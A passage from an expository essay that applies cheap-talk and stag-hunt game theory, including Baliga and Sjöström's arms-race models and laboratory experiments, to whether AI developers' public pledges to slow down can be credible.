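Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. They had little theory to support this, but they drew a parallel with antitrust law. Suppose a firm tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm returns to full production as soon as it catches the other cheating, and neither is too impatient, keeping the bargain is worthwhile, so the offer is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its competitor to cut output.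 If Aumann is right, such offers are harmless. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense supported the law. An AI company that says "we will slow if you do" is making the same kind of offer, though for a different purpose.

Later theorists have supported both sides. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, assumes that listeners either ignore a message or take it literally. She then repeatedly removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If the game passes both Farrell–Rabin tests, only the speaker's favourite equilibrium survives. In an investment game where two investors get 2 each, a lone investor loses 1 while the other player gains 1, and nobody gets anything if neither invests, Lo's procedure stops after one round. Saying "I won't invest" never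 helps any speaker, so everyone says "I will invest". The listener may still reasonably do either, so talk allows both players to invest but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain how talk could still help Artemis and Calliope. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and prefer to be honest when they have nothing to gain from lying. The simplest player in their model acts at random and truthfully says what it will do. A one-step thinker expects to meet such a player, so it believes what it hears. If it hears nothing, it hunts rabbits, because they are worth 7.5 on average against a random partner and the stag only 4.5. A two-step thinker expects to meet a one-step thinker, who will believe a promise to hunt stag, so it makes that promise and keeps it. Two players who both think at least two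 steps ahead always get the stag. A developer with an L of 40 would also need such reassurance, because against a rival that acts at random it gets 1.86 on average by racing and 1 by restraint.

Ellingsen and Östling report that talk has no effect in their model unless players have at least a slight preference for honesty. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, disputes Demichelis and Weibull's related finding that a tiny cost of lying leaves only the efficient outcome evolutionarily stable. In experiments, Charness found that promises of this kind worked very well when subjects made them before choosing their action, while Clark and colleagues found that subjects broke such agreements more often than they kept them.

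Aumann's argument shows that a self-committing pledge need not be informative, but it leaves open that two players who both want the stag, and know this about each other, could get it by talking. AI developers have a harder problem because they don't know whether their rivals want mutual cooperation.

### A frightened developer makes a pledge

The developer with an L of 40 is in Artemis's position. If its rival also has an L of 40 and believes the pledge, the rival holds back, because holding back gives it 6 rather than 5. The developer prefers to keep its word for the same reason, so the pledge is self-committing.

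The pledge would not be self-committing if the rival's L were 20. That rival would get 7 by racing against a restrained developer and 6 by matching its restraint, so it would race if it believed the pledge. The developer would then get −4 by keeping the pledge and −1.28 by breaking it. A developer that makes one public pledge to several rivals may therefore have good reason to keep it towards some but not others.

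Even between two developers with an L of 40, the pledge is not self-signaling. A developer that plans to race gets 5 if its rival holds back and −1.28 if it doesn't, so it wants the rival to believe the pledge too. In general, such a developer gains

(9 − 0.1L) − (3.52 − 0.12L) = 5.48 + 0.02L

from its rival's restraint. Economists call a gain of this kind a positive spillover: one player benefits when the other holds back, whatever it does itself. The spillover is 5.48 for a developer with no fear of catastrophe at all, 6.28 at an L of 40 and 7.48 at an L of 100. It grows with L because a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%, and a more frightened developer minds those two percentage points more.

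Fear also strengthens the incentive to keep the pledge. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 6 by doing the same and 9 − 0.1L by racing, so it gains 0.1L − 3 by keeping its pledge. That is a loss of 1 when L is 20, and a gain of 1 when L is 40 and 7 when L is 100. Shared fear can therefore make both sides want to keep a pledge they would otherwise break, but it never gives a developer that plans to race a reason to admit it.

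### How a small benefit can destroy trust

Baliga and Morris study this problem in a model where only the speaker knows its own cost of investing. Two firms that do business with each other must each decide whether to invest in new software. Investing costs a firm c, and each firm earns a return of 100 only if both invest. Each firm also receives x whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The listener's cost is 90, and both firms know it. The speaker's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5. A speaker with a cost of 110 plays the same part as a dominant racer, because it would lose money by investing even if the listener invested too, and so never invests.

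Without talk, neither side invests. The listener gains 10 from investing if the speaker also invests and loses 90 if the speaker doesn't, so it invests only if it is at least 90% sure that the speaker will. It can be at most 80% sure, because one speaker in five has the high cost. A low-cost speaker can work this out, so it doesn't invest either.

Now the speaker may announce its cost before the firms choose. These are its payoffs for two values of x:

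| | Both invest | Only the listener invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, x = −1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| High cost, x = −1 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Low cost, x = +1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| High cost, x = +1 | −9 | 1 | 0 |

When x is −1, the speaker can tell the truth and the listener can believe it. A low-cost speaker says its cost is low, both invest, and the speaker gets 9 instead of 0. A high-cost speaker could trick the listener into investing, but it would lose 1, so it prefers to be honest.

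When x is +1, the high-cost speaker stands to gain 1 by claiming to have a low cost, so it does. The listener's belief returns to 80%, and nobody invests. Joint investment is now worth 11 to each firm instead of 9, and that increase is why they can no longer reach it. The honest speaker loses 11 because the high-cost speaker is tempted to lie for a gain of 1.

A negative spillover isn't always enough to make talk honest. Baliga and Morris also consider a low-cost speaker with an x of −11, who would get −1 if both firms invested and so prefers that neither does. The game is self-signaling, but this speaker pretends to have a high cost so that the listener will stay out. Honest talk also requires that the speaker like the outcome of honesty. Developers in the AI example meet this condition, since mutual restraint gives them 6 and a mutual race at most 3.52, so the spillover condition is the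 only one they fail.

### When talk cannot change what the listener does

Baliga and Morris consider games in which only one player has private information, the listener has two possible actions, and every type of speaker prefers the same one of those actions, whatever the speaker does. They prove that in every equilibrium of such a game, the listener behaves the same way after every message that speakers actually send.

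Suppose one message made the listener more likely than another to take the action that all speakers want. A speaker about to send the other message could do better by switching, without changing what it planned to do. So nobody would send the less persuasive message.

The AI example meets these conditions if one developer's L is private and its rival can only race or hold back. Every developer, whatever its L, prefers that its rival hold back. A developer that holds back gets 6 if its rival does too and −0.1L if the rival races, while a developer that races gains 5.48 + 0.02L from its rival's restraint. In the Bayes example, a pledge raised the rival's confidence from 60% to 75%, enough to make a rival with an L of 40 hold back. The rival assumed that 45% of insincere developers would pledge, but if a pledge made it hold back, all of them would, and its confidence would stay at 60%.

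If the rival's L is 35, it needs 85% confidence to refrain from racing. The result allows the pledge to raise its confidence to 75%, because the rival will still race and nobody gains by lying to it. Under these conditions, a costless pledge can therefore still change a rival's beliefs, provided the change does not affect what the rival does.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) also finds that costless messages are uninformative in a model of conflict where bad types never cooperate, because all types want the other side to be more cooperative. However, an arbitrarily small difference between types in the cost of a message is enough for messages to carry some information. Such a difference might arise if a developer's staff would find a false pledge slightly harder to defend than a true one, though the pledge would then not strictly be cheap talk.

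Baliga and Morris's conditions are restrictive, and their result often fails without them. If the listener has three possible actions, speakers who rank those actions identically may still disagree about gambles between them. In one of their examples, the listener responds to one message by choosing the speaker's favourite action with probability 4/5 and its least favourite with probability 1/5, and to the other message by choosing the middle action. Some speakers prefer the gamble, while others are exactly indifferent and choose their message at random. The messages carry information, but Baliga and Morris call such communication very fragile. An AI company can respond to a rival's pledge in many ways between a full pause and full speed, so the condition that the listener has only two actions doesn't strictly hold. But it is hard to imagine a company answering a pledge with this kind of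 gamble.

A more realistic exception arises when the two players' private information is correlated. In another example, each of two messages persuades a different type of listener to invest and deters the other type. Every speaker wants the listener to invest, and its own private information helps it guess which type it faces, so it chooses the message likely to persuade that type. AI developers study similar systems and may find similar dangers in them, so their fears could well be correlated. But the exception also requires the speaker to be unsure which message will persuade its rival, and there is little doubt about that with a plain pledge of restraint.

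The result also holds when both players have private information, as long as it is uncorrelated and only one of them talks, but it can fail if both talk. In *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Morris (1998) had claimed more broadly that talk cannot add equilibrium outcomes if each player's preference over the other's action is independent of its own action and type. In the 2002 paper, they gave an example with two talkers and acknowledged that one of their earlier propositions was false as stated.

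### Punishing the developer that lied

Farrell and Rabin mention in a footnote how an offer to cut output could become self-signaling. In their main example, a firm that cheats keeps the profit it made while its competitor was fooled, and its only punishment is a return to normal competition, which leaves it no worse off than if it had never made the offer. If the punishment were harsh enough, a firm that planned to cheat would not want its competitor to believe it. They think this "may be the case in practice".

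With an L of 20, a developer gets 7 if it pledges restraint and then races alone, and 1.12 if it races openly against a racing rival. A punishment for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 5.88 to stop this developer from pledging. A punishment of 2, if it were certain, would not stop the pledge but would make the developer keep it, since the developer gains only 1 by racing against a restrained rival. The highest punishment any developer needs before it will match a rival's restraint is 3, for one with no fear at all, whereas stopping a developer that intends to cheat from pledging always takes more than 5.48.

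It is hard to find a punishment that a rival could impose for a broken pledge. The obvious response is to race, but the rival would also have raced if it had never believed the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks away from pacing does no worse than in an open race, even if its rival notices at once. Faster detection can make a pledge worth keeping, but a firm set on racing still loses nothing by making one.

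Other punishments have a similar weakness. Employees who joined a company because of its pledge may leave when it breaks its word, but the company would not have had them without the pledge. A state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman fear, but it would have the same reason to attack a rival that had promised nothing, so the threat deters racing but not lying. To make a pledge self-signaling, a punishment has to hurt a developer that raced after promising restraint more than one that raced openly. A government could do this by fining companies that break their public safety commitments, but the pledges would then be binding and no longer cheap talk.

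Timing is also a problem. In the output example, the firms compete repeatedly, so they can always punish cheating later. A developer that races alone may gain a lead that its rival can never close, or cause a catastrophe, and in either case punishment comes too late. Punishment is more plausible for smaller promises that recur, such as delaying each new model for testing.

### A racer that wants company

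V. Bhaskar pointed out to Baliga and Morris that their example depends on the spillover to only one type, the high-cost speaker who will never invest. As long as that speaker loses when the listener invests, it has no reason to pose as a low-cost one, and honest talk works. This holds however much the listener and the low-cost speaker benefit from each other's investment.

In an AI race, then, a frightened developer's wish for a restrained rival doesn't undermine its pledge. The pledge is hard to believe because dominant racers also want restrained rivals. If they preferred their rivals to race, they would not make the pledge, and a rival could believe those who did.

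Some developers might have this preference. A company that relies on copying the leader's methods needs the leader to keep discovering things. Another might cite its rival's progress to persuade investors or a government that it must keep going, and fear pressure to pause if the rival did. But these benefits would have to be large. For a racer with an L of 20, copying would have to add more than 5.88 to the 1.12 that it otherwise gets in a mutual race. A laggard that hopes to overtake the leader, like the one in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, would instead want the leader to pause.

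A pledge can carry information even if only some dominant racers are of this kind. Suppose that 60 developers in 100 are sincere, 20 are racers who want a restrained rival, and 20 are racers who would rather their rival raced. The sincere developers and the first group of racers pledge, and the others stay silent. Of the 80 that pledge, 60 are sincere, or 75%. That is the same confidence as in the Bayes example, but this time no developer has a reason to change its message. A rival with an L of 40 would hold back. But it would need reason to think that about half of all dominant racers want it to race, which seems unlikely among leading companies that compete for the same customers.

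## Can talk help when every developer wants its rival to slow down?

When only one developer has private information and does the talking, its pledge cannot change a rival's choice between racing and restraint, because the developer would send whichever message worked best, whatever its private information. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two states that both have private information and can both talk before deciding whether to build new weapons. Each state wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it does itself, just as AI developers want their rivals to hold back. The paper finds that without talk, even a tiny chance of facing a state that would arm no matter what its rival did can make a race certain, but that with talk the chance of a race can fall almost to zero.

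In AI terms, the model gives each developer a private cost of racing, c, which covers everything it dislikes about racing. This includes the danger from its own systems, so a developer worried about that danger has a high c. A developer that races alone also gains µ, and one that holds back while its rival races loses d.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shows restraint | 0 | −d |
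| Developer races | µ − c | −c |

If the rival races with probability p, racing pays (1 − p)µ − c on average and restraint pays −pd. Racing is therefore better when

c < µ + p(d − µ)

A developer whose c is below µ is a dominant racer. One whose c is between µ and d is in a stag hunt and prefers to do whatever its rival does.

### How fear spreads from a few developers to all of them

In an invented example, µ = 1, d = 10 and there are three types of developer. Each developer knows its own type and the share of each type, but not its rival's type.

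| Type | Cost of racing | Share of developers | Races if the chance that its rival races is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 0.5 | 5% | always races |
| Fairly tough | 1.4 | 45% | 4.4% |
| Normal | 5.2 | 50% | 46.7% |

Only the very tough are dominant racers. In about 90% of pairs, neither developer is one, and both would be happiest if nobody raced. But without talk everybody races:

1. The very tough race, so every developer faces at least a 5% chance that its rival will race.
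2. At 5%, a fairly tough developer gets −0.45 on average by racing and −0.50 by holding back, so it races too.
3. Now half of all developers are racing. A normal developer gets −4.70 by racing and −5.00 by holding back, so it also races.

Fairly tough developers race because of the very tough, and normal developers race because the fairly tough do. The very tough alone are too rare to make normal developers race.

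Baliga and Sjöström let costs vary continuously and give an exact condition for fear to spread all the way. Write F(c) for the share of developers whose cost is below c. The "multiplier condition" is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

A developer with cost c that expects everyone with a lower cost to race loses F(c) × d on average if it holds back and c if it races. When the condition holds, each type races because the types with slightly lower costs do, and a mutual race is the only equilibrium as long as there are some dominant racers, however rare. When the condition fails and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium with some restraint.

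If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8 and d is 10, the condition holds. If µ is 0.1, only 1.25% of developers are dominant racers. Fear of them raises the share that races to 2.8%. Fear of that larger group raises it to 4.7%, then 7.1%, and after fourteen rounds of this reasoning everyone races.

The condition fails if nearly all developers have similar costs well above µ, because then few have a lower cost than the typical developer and the spread stops early. So the trouble comes from uncertainty about how frightened the rival is, as well as from a lack of fear.

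Some developers may be frightened enough to hold back even against a racer. The 2004 model excludes them, but Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, include them and find that they limit how far racing spreads. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 12, µ = 1 and d = 10, one developer in twelve is a dominant racer and one in six holds back whatever its rival does. Without talk, there is only one equilibrium, in which a third of developers race, four times the share of dominant racers.

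Knowing one developer's type for certain can also stop the contagion. In the three-type example, suppose evaluators could prove that one developer was normal. That developer faces only a 5% chance of meeting a very tough rival, so it can hold back, and a fairly tough or normal rival that knows this can hold back too. In one equilibrium, both then hold back 95% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström make the general point that no contagion can occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge.

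### Two words that change the outcome

Now suppose both developers say either "dove" or "hawk" at the same time before they choose. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, very tough and normal developers say "dove", and fairly tough ones say "hawk". If both say "dove", normal developers hold back and very tough ones race. If both say "hawk", both hold back. If their messages differ, both race.

| | Rival is very tough ("dove") | Rival is fairly tough ("hawk") | Rival is normal ("dove") |
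|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is very tough ("dove") | both race | both race | developer races alone |
| Developer is fairly tough ("hawk") | both race | both hold back | both race |
| Developer is normal ("dove") | rival races alone | both race | both hold back |

Once the messages are sent, these choices are in each developer's interest. When two normal developers have both sent "dove", each thinks there is a 9% chance that its rival will race, so its average payoff is −0.91 if it holds back and −4.29 if it races. When two fairly tough developers have both sent "hawk", they know that neither is a dominant racer, and each gets 0 by holding back and −0.4 by racing. When one has sent "dove" and the other "hawk", each expects its rival to race, so racing is better than holding back and losing 10.

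Developers must also prefer the word that the equilibrium assigns them. Here is what each type gets on average from each word if it then makes its best choice:

| Type | Says "dove" | Says "hawk" | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | **0.00** | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Fairly tough | −0.90 | **−0.77** | −1.40 |
| Normal | **−2.84** | −2.86 | −5.20 |

No type of developer gains by sending a different message, and all three types do better than they would without talk. Both developers show restraint in about 45% of cases, up from 0% without talk. Pairs of normal developers account for 25 percentage points of that, and pairs of fairly tough ones for the other 20. Both developers still race about half the time, and in the remaining 5% of cases a very tough developer races alone against a normal one.

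A developer that says "dove" meets a restrained rival 50% of the time, and one that says "hawk" only 45% of the time. But a developer that says "hawk" always knows what its rival will do, while one that says "dove" may have to guess. A very tough developer will race whatever its rival does, so it says "dove" to get the higher chance of a restrained rival. A fairly tough developer wants above all to match its rival, so it says "hawk" and accepts the lower chance in return for certainty. This trade isn't available when only one side has private information, because the speaker then has nothing to learn from the conversation.

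### Which word should reassure a rival?

Of every 100 developers, 55 say "dove", and of those, 50 are normal and 5 are very tough. Hearing "dove" therefore raises the probability that a rival is normal from 50% to 91%, but it also raises the probability that the rival is very tough, and so a dominant racer, from 5% to 9%.

"Dove" is still good news, because it rules out fairly tough developers, who would otherwise have raced out of fear. It would carry no information if nobody said "hawk". But "dove" doesn't help separate sincere developers from insincere ones, because the ratio of normal developers to very tough ones stays at ten to one after the message. Only "hawk" shows that a developer is not very tough, meaning one that would race whatever its rival did. It cuts that probability from 5% to zero.

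A more natural code, in which every tough developer says "hawk" and only normal ones say "dove", would not work. One in ten developers saying "hawk" would be very tough, which is enough to make the fairly tough ones race when both sides say "hawk". Normal developers would also race against a rival that said "hawk". A very tough developer that told the truth would therefore always face a racing rival, so it would say "dove" instead. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under the multiplier condition, any code that simply separates tougher developers from gentler ones makes a race certain.

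The useful admission from an AI developer might be, "We would hold back if we were certain that you would, but very little doubt would make us race." In the example, a fairly tough developer must be more than 95% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, compared with 53% for a normal one. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if others did and if systems existed to verify it. This somewhat resembles the tough developer's admission, although a gentler developer might want verification too. A vow to win whatever others do would instead reveal a dominant racer, which gains nothing by admitting that it is one.

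Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) described President Trump's position in September 2026 as being that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. A fairly tough player would say something close to this, and in this equilibrium it should make China less worried that the United States is a dominant racer. But that depends on China interpreting the statement this way, and it may not, because a president who talks about China is also talking to voters.

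AI companies mostly say "dove". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. If each lab had spoken independently, with the shares in the example, the chance of four doves would have been only 9%. Unanimity would be more likely if every type saw an advantage in saying "dove".

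The equilibrium also requires both developers to commit to a word before hearing the other's, but Musk and Altman were answering an essay that Amodei had already published. Suppose a fairly tough developer has just heard its rival say "dove". If it replies "hawk", both race and it gets −1.40. If it replies "dove" and then races, it gets −0.49. Every type does best by repeating what the first speaker said, so the second speaker's word carries no information. Companies that wanted to learn from one another this way would have to submit sealed statements and open them together.

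Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the change would have a cost and be worth it. But a developer can predict a cost without bearing it, so a very tough developer could say that too.

Baliga and Sjöström find all three strategies in history. They describe Britain before the First World War as a sincere dove. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish stance and the arms race continued. Hitler was an insincere dove, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it, as a fairly tough type might. The cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since Baliga and Sjöström could assign each leader a type after seeing what he did. They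 knew Hitler was insincere only from what followed. As the model predicts, a sincere leader would have said the same thing in 1935.

### How rare do dominant racers have to be?

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem says that if the multiplier condition holds, talk can bring the probability of restraint as close to 100% as one likes, provided µ is small enough. Two cutoffs, cL and cH, divide developers into very tough (below cL), fairly tough (between them) and normal (above cH). They solve

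[F(cH) − F(cL)] × cL = (1 − F(cH)) × µ

[1 − 2(F(cH) − F(cL))] × cH = F(cL) × d

A developer exactly at cL does equally well by saying "hawk" or by saying "dove" and racing, while one exactly at cH does equally well by saying "hawk" or by saying "dove" and meaning it.

The theorem doesn't show how small µ has to be. In the cases calculated from the equations with costs spread evenly between 0 and 8 and d = 10, mutual restraint never happens without talk.

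| Dominant racers | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal | Mutual restraint with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 97.3% | 95% |
| 0.125% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 85% |
| 1.25% | 15.0% | 6.6% | 78.5% | 62% |
| 6.25% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 60.9% | 41% |

Talk helps a great deal in every row, but with these numbers it nearly eliminates the race only when about one developer in 8,000 is a dominant racer. Insincere doves are much more common than dominant racers. In the third row, 15% of developers say "dove" and race, although only 1.25% would race against a rival they were sure would hold back. The others in this group race because they aren't sure their rival will hold back and they don't mind racing much. Once dominant racers exceed about 7.6% of developers, the equations have no solution and this kind of talk fails.

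The three-type example is fragile too. If the share of very tough developers rises from 5% to 6% and the share of normal ones falls by the same amount, a normal developer gets −2.94 by saying "dove" and −2.86 by saying "hawk". It therefore switches to "hawk", and the arrangement no longer holds.

A large gain from racing alone has the same effect. If the gain µ is 1.3 instead of 1, a fairly tough developer does better by saying "dove" and racing (−0.75) than by admitting that it is tough (−0.77). A larger µ also turns more developers into dominant racers, so the two problems occur together. This is a serious difficulty for AI, where µ is large if a few months' lead could bring lasting dominance. Baliga and Sjöström observe that nothing can persuade a player to trust an opponent that is likely to be a dominant racer.

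Even when talk works, some normal developers will suffer for trusting a rival. Any cheap-talk equilibrium in which a race is not certain must let dominant racers race alone against peaceful rivals, because dominant racers would never reveal their type. In the example, a normal developer that exchanges dove messages with its rival accepts a 9% risk of losing 10 because the alternative is to race against everyone.

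Talk also cannot remove the fear of accidents. The economist Thomas Schelling described rivals who might attack because of a false alarm, and Baliga and Sjöström accept that cheap talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. An AI developer might wrongly conclude from a leak or a large chip order that its rival had begun a secret training run. The rival's honest account of its preferences would not make that mistake less likely.

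There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which developers ignore what their rivals say and race. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) shows how a rival might come to dismiss such statements. The Chinese newspaper concluded that the American executives' real motive in September was "maintaining market dominance", pointing out that their companies were speeding up on computing power and new models. There is also a second informative equilibrium, with different cutoffs, in which mutual restraint happens only about half the time even when dominant racers are extremely rare. Rivals who agreed to take each other seriously might still settle on this worse equilibrium.

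### Slowing down by degrees, and talking through a mediator

Real developers can slow down a little. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies games in which players choose a level of action and want to raise it when others raise theirs. Its main example is a market in which each firm gains when its competitors charge more. If firms have private information about demand, and prices cover costs, firms learn nothing from public cheap talk, because every firm sends the message that raises its competitors' prices most.

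Baliga and Sjöström's hawks avoid this problem because their rival switches between racing and restraint depending on what both sides have said. In Dai and Merotto's market, a firm's message changes a competitor's price by the same amount whatever the competitor has said. A firm therefore can't accept worse behaviour from its competitors in return for better information about them. If AI developers adjust their speed in small steps, their public statements may be less informative than the three-type example suggests.

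A mediator can make the trade possible again. Firms report privately to the mediator, which recommends a price to each. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its competitors on average, but it learns more from its recommendation about what they will do. This can work only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. It never works when the private information is about costs, because the firms that want to charge more are then the ones that gain less from their competitors' higher prices.

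Applying Dai and Merotto's line to restraint instead of price means asking whether the developers most inclined to hold back also gain most from a rival's restraint. They do in the earlier example, where the gain from a rival's restraint rises with the catastrophe loss L. AI developers therefore fall on the favourable side of the line, as far as the analogy goes, and a neutral body that heard each company in private might learn things that press statements would not reveal.

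### An outsider who starts a race by talking

Cheap talk can also make matters worse when it comes from a third party. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an outsider who knows one player's type and wants that player to be aggressive and the other to be peaceful. Both players know what the outsider wants. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

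An investor might profit when developer A races, want developer B to hold back, and know how A's leaders think. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 12, µ = 1 and d = 10, both developers hold back 44% of the time if the investor says nothing and nobody expects it to speak.

In the equilibrium with provocation, the investor publicly calls for a race only if A's cost is between about 6.0 and 8.5. B understands that A will now race, so B races unless its own cost is above 10. A expects this and races too, although it would have held back if the investor had kept quiet. The call is believable because the investor makes it only when it will change A's decision. If A would race or hold back regardless, the call would only make B more aggressive.

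The investor's silence is harmful too. B infers from it that A isn't in the middle range, where developers would have held back if there had been no investor. That makes A more likely to race, so B races if its cost is below 6.7, instead of below 4 as it would without the investor. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark was a clue. Over all cases, mutual restraint falls from 44% to 13%, and every type of A and B is worse off. A second provocateur on B's side would not necessarily add to the harm, because A would learn something about B from its messages and might become harder to provoke.

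Neither A nor B can safely be the only one to ignore the investor, since each expects the other to react. If B proposed that they both ignore the investor, A might suspect a trick, as in Aumann's objection, because B wants A to hold back whatever B plans to do. A leader who fails to respond to a provocation may also look weak at home.

An outsider who wants peace has no such power. If both developers know that a campaigner wants them to hold back, the campaigner's message reveals nothing about A, because the campaigner will always send the most calming message available. This holds as long as each developer becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from its rival, as in a stag hunt. Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, contrasts this with the game of chicken, in which a player backs down if it expects its rival to be aggressive. AI developers would be playing chicken if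 a mutual race were so dangerous that each would rather lose than join one. A peace campaigner can then influence them, but only by calming one and emboldening the other.

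## What happens when people talk before a stag hunt?

Since around 1990, economists have paid volunteers to play stag hunts with and without a chance to talk first. The volunteers usually don't know who their partner is, and they change partners after every round so that they can't build a reputation. Without talk, most of them end up hunting rabbits, although they would all earn more if they all hunted the stag. Talk usually helps, but how much it helps varies a great deal.

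In the best-known experiment, which Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published in 1992, pairs almost never hunted stag together when they couldn't talk. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports that they did so 53% of the time when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. Crawford thinks the messages reassured players who wanted the stag but were unsure of each other, which would explain why it helped to hear from both sides.

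Two-way talk helps less when players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In experiments on such a game, pairs coordinated 95% of the time when one player spoke, 55% when both did and 41% when neither did. If AI companies all wanted a slowdown but disagreed about its terms, a single proposal might work better than several.

The 53% comes from the second half of a 22-round session. Charness reports that with one-way talk, both players chose the stag 65% of the time in the first half, so the talk seems to have become less effective as players gained experience.

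### Testing Aumann's argument

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is worthless because a rabbit hunter would make it too. The 1992 experiment doesn't test this argument, because its rabbit hunters earned 800 whatever their partner did and so had nothing to gain from a false promise. Clark and colleagues used games in which a rabbit hunter earns more if the partner hunts stag, as did Charness.

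| | Cooper and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | Charness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Player hunts rabbits, partner hunts stag | 800 | 900 | 80 |
| Player hunts stag, partner hunts rabbits | 0 | 0 | 50, 10 or 0 |
| Both hunt rabbits | 800 | 700 | 70 |
| Confidence needed to hunt stag | 80% | 88% | 67%, 86% or 88% |
| Who sends a message | one or both | both | one |

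Clark and colleagues found much less cooperation than the 1992 experiment when they used a game in which a player could profit from lying. Players hunted stag 19% of the time without talk and 42% with it, although 81% of their messages promised stag. Even when both players had promised it, they kept their word only half the time. In the same team's rerun of the 1992 game, where a liar could not profit, players promised stag about as often (85%) but kept a mutual promise 96% of the time.

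Charness got a very different result with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds in groups of six. One player in each pair wrote "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, and then both chose. Players hunted stag 35% of the time without messages and 91% of the time with them. The results were almost the same whether a player needed to be 67% or 88% sure that the partner would hunt stag to prefer hunting it too.

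Politeness alone does not explain why the students kept their word. Charness also had some of them play a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating a cooperative partner paid 120 instead of 90. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those who promised kept their word.

### Does it matter whether the choice comes first?

Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of choice and message matters, by making some senders commit to an action before writing their message, with the listener's full knowledge. The results show how often each kind of sender promised stag:

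| | Message, then choice | Choice, then message |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who hunted stag | 300 of 330 | 85 of 180 |
| Of these, promised stag | 296 (99%) | 84 (99%) |
| Senders who hunted rabbits | 30 of 330 | 95 of 180 |
| Of these, promised stag | 19 (63%) | 63 (66%) |
| Promises that were true | 94% | 57% |

Rabbit hunters falsely promised to hunt stag about equally often in both versions. Stag hunters made the promise only about one and a half times as often as rabbit hunters, so it was about equally weak evidence in each version. By Bayes' rule, it raised the probability that a sender was hunting stag from 91% to 94% in one version and from 47% to 57% in the other.

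Talk succeeded mainly because far fewer senders hunted rabbits when they could speak before choosing, and less because it helped listeners tell honest senders from dishonest ones. A sender who expects the listener to believe a promise does best by keeping it, and most seem to have reasoned this way. When senders chose before speaking, cooperation was not statistically distinguishable from cooperation without any talk.

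That comparison rests on only six groups, and they varied widely. In one, players who promised to hunt stag always did, while in another they almost always hunted rabbit. But the pattern fits Farrell's suggestion, and it means that a pledge made while the decision is still open can be useful to AI developers even if it reveals little about who is sincere.

### Why did the two experiments differ?

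Charness offers several explanations. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, and a handwritten note may seem more sincere than a message on a computer. The Barcelona students may also have been more optimistic about one another. They hunted stag more often than Clark's subjects even without talk, which gives this last idea some support. The first explanation fits less well with the 1992 experiment, in which two messages worked better than one, although nobody in that experiment had a reason to lie.

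The payoffs may also have mattered. In Clark's game, a rabbit hunter gains 200 by persuading the partner to hunt stag, which is two-thirds of the 300 that each player gains when both switch from rabbits to stag. In Charness's games, the fraction is half. For an AI developer with an L of 40, it is about 86%, since a racer gains 6.28 if only its rival switches to restraint and 7.28 if both switch. If this fraction explains the difference, AI developers should expect results closer to Clark's than to Charness's, or worse. But none of these experiments varied the fraction while keeping everything else the same.

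Clark and colleagues removed the incentive to mislead in a third game, giving players a clear reason to report their intentions truthfully, but this didn't lead more of them to hunt stag. Charness reports that players promised stag only about half the time and hunted it about 30% of the time, compared with 42% in the game that rewarded lying. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, quotes the team's observation that many subjects seemed to use communication "to secure the Pareto dominated outcome", in which both hunt rabbits. Honest talk helped them agree, but many agreed on the worse option because it was safer. Rivals who believe each other completely may still use their conversation to confirm that both will race.

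### When players don't know what their partner wants

In all these experiments, both players could see the payoffs, but AI developers can't see how much a rival fears catastrophe. McDaniel came closer to their situation by telling only one player whether the pair was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The other player knew only that one of the two games was 70% likely. The informed player could then send a message about what they would do.

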